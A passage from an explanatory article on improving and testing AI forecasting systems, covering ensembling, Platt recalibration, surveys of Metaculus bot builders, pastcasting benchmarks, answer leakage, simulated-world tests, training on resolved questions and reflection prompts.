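| Detailed forecasting advice for Opus 4.6, which does its own research | 0.000 |
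| Average of four forecasting agents instead of the best one | 0.005 |
| Recalibration of yes-or-no forecasts | 0.016 |

Most of these gains depend on the rest of the system. Letting the model do its own research helped Opus more than any other change but did not help Gemini. The advice helped Gemini a good deal and made no difference for Opus, though the two also differed in where their research came from. A developer who tested either change on only one model would have misjudged its effect on the other model.

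The choice of search company seems to matter less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model and different search setups and found no clear winner. Allowing more reasoning helped more consistently. When Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, all eight scored better at the higher level. If effort made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256. They aren't fully independent, because all the models answered the same questions.

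Asking one model the same question repeatedly has limited value. Liptay and colleagues ran an Opus 4.6 agent eight times on 200 difficult questions, and its forecasts for a question typically varied by about 8 percentage points. Averaging removes only this variation, so averaging even unlimited runs would lower the Brier score on those questions by roughly 0.08², or 0.006. On 45% of the questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%, so their average was too.

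Adding other systems can help more, but only if they are good. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer 2026, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In spring, a team of two beat the best bot alone, teams of up to about ten did equally well, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which protects against a few wild answers but not against a majority of mediocre ones.

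#### Recalibration

The usual final adjustment is Platt scaling, which changes a probability $p$ to $p'$ with two numbers fitted on past results:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

If $b$ is zero, this is the extremizing formula. Otherwise, $b$ moves every forecast in the same direction, so a negative $b$ helps a system whose probabilities are generally too high. With $a=1$ and $b=-0.4$, forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% become 14%, 40% and 73%.

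Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts with Platt scaling lowered their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Newer systems have less to gain. Recalibration can remove only the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, and on BTF-2 that error was 0.005 for Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.20, the worst forecaster of the four models tested, had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, so it had the least to gain.

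### Two surveys of bot makers

After each tournament, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and compares their answers with the results. For fall 2025, 39 developers answered, 29 of whom had won prizes. Two practices stood out among the winners. Bots tended to score better if they capped their forecasts, for instance between 2% and 98% (a correlation of +0.48), or if they explicitly worked out base rates (+0.38). Both findings made sense, and developers could easily have adopted either practice.

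Neither held up in spring 2026, when Metaculus repeated the survey and compared the answers with the scores of 42 bots.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Works out explicit base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Uses more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
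| Took more hours to develop | +0.08 | +0.32 |

Small samples explain part of the change. With about 40 bots, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.3 in either direction, so the spring figures are compatible with either habit helping or hurting modestly. Capping was also the strongest result among the fall winners, so luck probably inflated it.

The two surveys also measured different things. The fall figures for capping and base rates compare winners with other winners, while the spring figures include losing bots. The fall analysis used total scores, which rise as a good bot answers more questions. The spring analysis used the average score per question and left out bots that answered fewer than 100. A careful developer may both cap forecasts and keep the bot running reliably, so that it answers more questions. Capping would then be associated with a high total score even if it didn't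 improve any forecasts.

Capping may also have helped in the past but no longer help now. Metaculus's scores are logarithmic, so capping a 99.9% forecast at 98% loses about 2 points if the event happens and gains about 300 if it doesn't. The cap therefore raises the average score only if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 157 times. Early bots sometimes misread a question or treated an open one as already settled, and may well have been wrong that often. A model that makes fewer such mistakes would gain less from a cap, and might even score worse with one.

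None of the 33 features Metaculus examined in its spring survey was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. With that many features, one or two should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Four did: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, checking similar questions or markets, collecting text directly from websites, and spending more hours on development. The correction requires the smallest of 33 p-values to be below about 0.0015, or the second smallest to be below 0.003, and so on, but the smallest was 0.007. If the fall survey had examined as many features, its result for capping (p = 0.005) would have failed too.

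By the same calculation, about a third of the four spring results would be false, so two or three may reflect real advantages. But acting on them is risky. GPT-5.4, for example, had the strongest correlation with success of any feature, yet it was clearly less accurate on BTF-2 than Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Good developers may simply have preferred it that season.

Because a cap is a mechanical rule, developers can save each forecast before and after applying it and score both versions, so they don't need a survey to decide whether to cap. Surveys are more useful for suggesting ideas to test, which is how Metaculus describes its own survey.

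### Testing on past questions

Pastcasting is AI developers' term for testing a forecaster on past questions. It is a form of hindcasting in which the forecaster can read and search. It requires questions with known outcomes and a copy of the web from before those outcomes.

FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, wrote the questions for its BTF-2 test in October 2025, about events up to the end of December. It saved about 10,000 web pages for each question before the answer was known. Agents taking the test can search only those pages, so every version of a system works with the same evidence. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the successor to BTF-2, a 1,907-question test called BTF-3. A full run takes a few hours and costs around $2,000, or about $1 per forecast.

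Small differences are easier to detect between these systems than between people because the systems are so similar. FutureSearch reports that its system beat the best single-model agent it tested by 0.010, give or take 0.003. At that precision, a few hundred questions would usually be enough to detect a gain of 0.01, far fewer than in the earlier example of two human methods.

FutureSearch tested the effect of the scaffold alone by running the same models and prompts in its own scaffold and in those supplied by the models' developers. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its developer's scaffold, at four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high reasoning effort, and at maximum effort it did worse by 0.007 in its developer's scaffold. The company would have wasted a lot of money if it had tested only GPT-5.5 and then switched every model to its developer's scaffold.

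The average also didn't show where Opus lost accuracy. With its developer's scaffold, Opus did slightly better than with FutureSearch's on 51% of questions, but its bad misses were larger, and they came from forecasts made 60 days ahead. The two scaffolds tied at 30 days, so a developer forecasting next month's events could reasonably use either. FutureSearch's is the better choice for forecasting further ahead.

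Liptay and colleagues also built a more elaborate system for BTF-2. It averages several runs, uses forecasts of related questions, recalibrates its forecasts, makes a forecast for a longer period before the one in question, and corrects for biases in its written reasoning. It scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6, and cost about three times as much. The paper doesn't show how much each technique contributed, and Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fit BTF-2's questions too closely.

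Live tournaments are a check on this. FutureSearch reported that its bot was first of 163 while the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament was still running. The ranking wasn't final, but Metaculus scored the forecasts, and nobody could have tuned a system to the questions in advance.

#### What the better system wrote about

Liptay and colleagues wanted to know how the better system's reasoning differed from that of ordinary agents. They had a Gemini model rank the ten parts of CHAMPS KNOW, the Good Judgment Project's training, by how prominent each was in each explanation. Pre-mortems and post-mortems ranked in the top three in 38% of the better system's explanations and 4–10% of the ordinary agents'. Considering other perspectives was also much more common in the better system's explanations.

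The better system's pre-mortems are weak evidence that AI forecasters should do more of them. That system had to write its explanations in a set structure, which the researchers say probably influenced the rankings. A system that must fill in a section on how it could be wrong will do so whether or not this changes the probability. Among human forecasters, the boxes for post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse scores. Neither correlation shows what effect the habit has. A fair test would run the same system with and without a pre-mortem, which is easy with AI. There is little reason to expect a large benefit, since asking a model to criticise its own forecast had almost no correlation with success in the spring survey (−0.07).

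The researchers learned more by studying the failed forecasts. Human experts examined 130 questions on which Opus 4.6 had done worst, either in absolute terms or compared with the better system, and found serious errors of judgment in 24. On one, Opus gave Brazil's lower house a 30% chance of approving a long-delayed recycling bill by the end of 2025. It made 17 searches about the bill's progress but never considered that Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and would want an achievement to present there. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit. On a second run, Opus did learn of the summit and still gave only 35%, so better searching alone wouldn't have fixed the forecast.

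Hindsight can still bias this comparison, although the paper calls it free of hindsight bias because the second system forecast without knowing the outcomes. The researchers used the outcomes to choose which questions to review, and picking cases where the second system did much better makes its reasoning look wise. Rerunning the agent is the stronger safeguard, because they kept an error only if it appeared in both runs, which excludes one-off slips. Human reviewers have no equivalent way to check whether a mistake was a habit.

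### Leakage

A pastcast does not test forecasting skill if the system can find out the answer. Information about the outcome can leak to the forecaster through the search tool or the model itself.

An ordinary search engine may return a page with the wrong date, or one updated since it first appeared. Frozen archives prevent this, and FutureSearch's servers block any document from after the simulated date. *FutureSim* (2026) is more realistic because it replays news day by day. Agents can search a collection of 7.36 million articles, but only those up to the current simulated date, and have no access to the live web.

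A filter meant to hide a question's answer from a forecasting agent can also help reveal it. One tool lets agents search the live web but uses both the question and its known answer to decide which pages to remove. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), what an agent can read may then depend on the outcome it has to forecast. For example, if the filter removes reports of a resignation that took place, the missing coverage could suggest that it happened. The paper's own benchmark selects pages by date without using the answer.

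Leakage through the model is harder to stop. If a model's training data includes the result of an election, even careful limits on its searches may not keep that result out of its forecasts. Liptay and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026. Its forecasts for BTF-2 appeared to use information from after October 2025, when the questions began.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this instruction and measured a 52% gap in Brier scores between pretended and real ignorance. The model probably can't leave out the outcome as a separate fact, because training on later events also affects which causes it emphasizes and which early signs it mentions. Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't reduce it much either.

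The reliable solution is to use only models whose training ended before the questions began, so every benchmark eventually becomes too old to test new models. BTF-2 can still compare scaffolds for models from early 2026, but a developer can't use it to choose between this month's models. FutureSearch also has to plan each new question set in advance, because it collects the web pages while the questions are still open. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* uses an existing news archive instead, so its designers can build a test for any past date the archive covers.

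### Simulated worlds

A developer can avoid leakage entirely by asking about a simulated world that isn't in any model's training data. Lee and colleagues have expanded ForecastBench-Sim, their test based on saved computer games, to three simulators: the strategy game Freeciv, a city-building game and an epidemic model. They pause a simulation, give 24 AI models a report on its state, and ask what will happen next. They then run the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random events.

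If the city has a fire in 20 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability $q$ of a fire is about 2%. The researchers can then score a forecast $f$ by $(f-q)^2$, the avoidable part of its expected Brier score, instead of scoring it against a single outcome that depends partly on luck. If a model forecasts 10%, they can detect the error from this one question. In the real world, they would need about 100 similar questions to detect it reliably.

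All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city game, giving averages from 5% to 30% for events whose true chance averaged 1.5%. Part of the overestimate comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected events that turned out to be rare, and a forecaster who can't fully tell rare events from common ones will overestimate any group selected that way. More capable models overestimated less.

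In Freeciv, no model beat a simple base rate on questions whose true probability was between 5% and 95%. The base rate's average error was 0.074, and the best model's was 0.103. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because they never received the replays of other games that the base rate came from. Still, it shows how much a forecaster can gain from a good reference class, even though explicit base rates had no visible benefit in the spring survey.

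The researchers also revealed one true fact about a game's future and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but by too much or too little, so their forecasts were no better on average than before. A single real question could not show whether a model had revised too much or too little, because nobody would know how large the right revision was.

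Some evidence suggests that faults found in simulations also occur in forecasts of real events. When models forecast quantities 150 turns ahead in a simulation, such as a civilization's size, they set their upper estimates too low. The outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but it did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of past measles cases in the United States. They haven't yet shown that fixing a fault in the simulator also fixes it in real forecasts. They also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the models might do better at higher settings.

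### Systems that learn from their results

Developers can also train a system on the outcomes of resolved questions. The model forecasts thousands of these questions, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to make better-scoring answers more likely. Luck affects each result but matters less over so many questions. Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained this way, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, compared with 0.211 for a model about seven times its size without this training.

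The gain from training a forecasting agent can't always be measured. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered a trained agent in three rounds of a live contest in September 2026 but didn't enter the untrained version, so the contest results can't show how much the training helped.

Other systems leave the model unchanged and give it a written memory of past forecasts. *ForecastCompass* (2026) stores lessons about which factors mattered in resolved questions and retrieves the relevant ones for each new question. It reports better accuracy and calibration, and that the lessons also helped in later periods and with other models. If that holds up, the memory could still be used after the model that produced it is replaced.

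*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for business forecasts at the travel company Trip.com. An agent adjusts a statistical forecast for events such as holidays. When the real figures arrive, it compares them with both the original and the adjusted forecast and records how large the adjustment should have been. In a test on one air route, the agent cut the statistical model's error over the Spring Festival holiday by 88%. But it did this by looking up sales around the previous year's festival, a small reference class. The paper doesn't compare the system with and without its memory.

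A model's recall of its training data can also cause problems. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asked models about events close to those they were forecasting. Models that gave confident but wrong answers about these events made forecasts further from market prices than models that answered that they didn't know. This is indirect evidence of error, because market prices aren't outcomes, but it suggests that a model should check the facts it already has before adding more.

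#### Reflection before the outcome

Many scaffolds prompt a model to reflect on its forecast before submitting it. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tried to find out which part of this reflection helps, using 310 cases from armed conflicts in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model forecast whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed a recent baseline by more than 30%, which happened in 21% of cases.

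They added the parts of reflection one at a time. They mainly measured performance by F1, a score that rises with both the share of escalations the model caught and the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 0.278 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 |
| Reflection with five diagnostic questions | 0.296 |
| The same, with a list of types of uncertainty but one response to all of them | 0.304 |
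| A different action for each type, with the type chosen at random | 0.338 |
| A different action for each type, with the type chosen by the model | 0.379 |

The diagnostic questions, including those that looked for a counterargument or weaknesses, added nothing, and naming the type of uncertainty added almost nothing. The gain appeared only when each type led to its own action, such as comparing sources one by one when they disagreed, or adjusting the baseline when a conflict had changed character. This plausibly applies to people too, since a forecaster can write "the sources disagree" in a review and then do nothing about it.

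The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A program that predicted escalation every time would catch all 65 escalations and have an F1 of 0.347, higher than every version except the last. The F1 scores and the shares of escalations caught imply that the last version gave about 170 warnings and the version without reflection about 115, so much of the last version's gain came from warning more often. After recalibration, all six versions had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166, so there is no sign that the probabilities improved.

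With the main model, Llama 3.3, the differences between neighbouring versions were also small enough to be due to chance. Linking types to actions did produce a significant gain with a second model, GPT-4o. The idea is worth testing on a larger scale, preferably in a test that scores probabilities.

### What fast testing can't fix

Human forecasters can't erase a memory, repeat a forecast eight times from the same starting point or try 20 scaffolds on the same 1,900 questions, as developers can with AI systems. But copies of one model resemble each other far more than people do. When Liptay and colleagues reran Opus 4.6 on whether Nigerian university staff would begin a new strike, it gave 72% the first time and 75% the second. In both runs it took a union leader's threats too literally, and no strike followed. A hundred more copies would probably have given similar forecasts, while a team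 of ten people might have included someone who knew that the union usually pauses to negotiate.

Systems from different developers also share errors if they use the same few models and the same news, so several matching forecasts of 75% may be closer to one independent forecast than to several.

New models also arrive before lessons about the old ones can be settled. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's plain baseline, which gives a model some news and a short prompt and combines five answers, placed second of 96 bots. That result suggested picking the best model and skipping the elaborate scaffold. But the best baseline placed 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. It had fallen from about the top 2% to about the top 10%, so scaffolds had begun to matter, though their advantage did not grow between fall and spring.

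The advantage of a good scaffold may also be brief. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A developer who spends six months perfecting a scaffold could find that the next model does as well without it, or even performs worse with it. It makes sense to treat each part of a scaffold as a temporary fix for a particular model's weaknesses, and to test removing it whenever the model changes.
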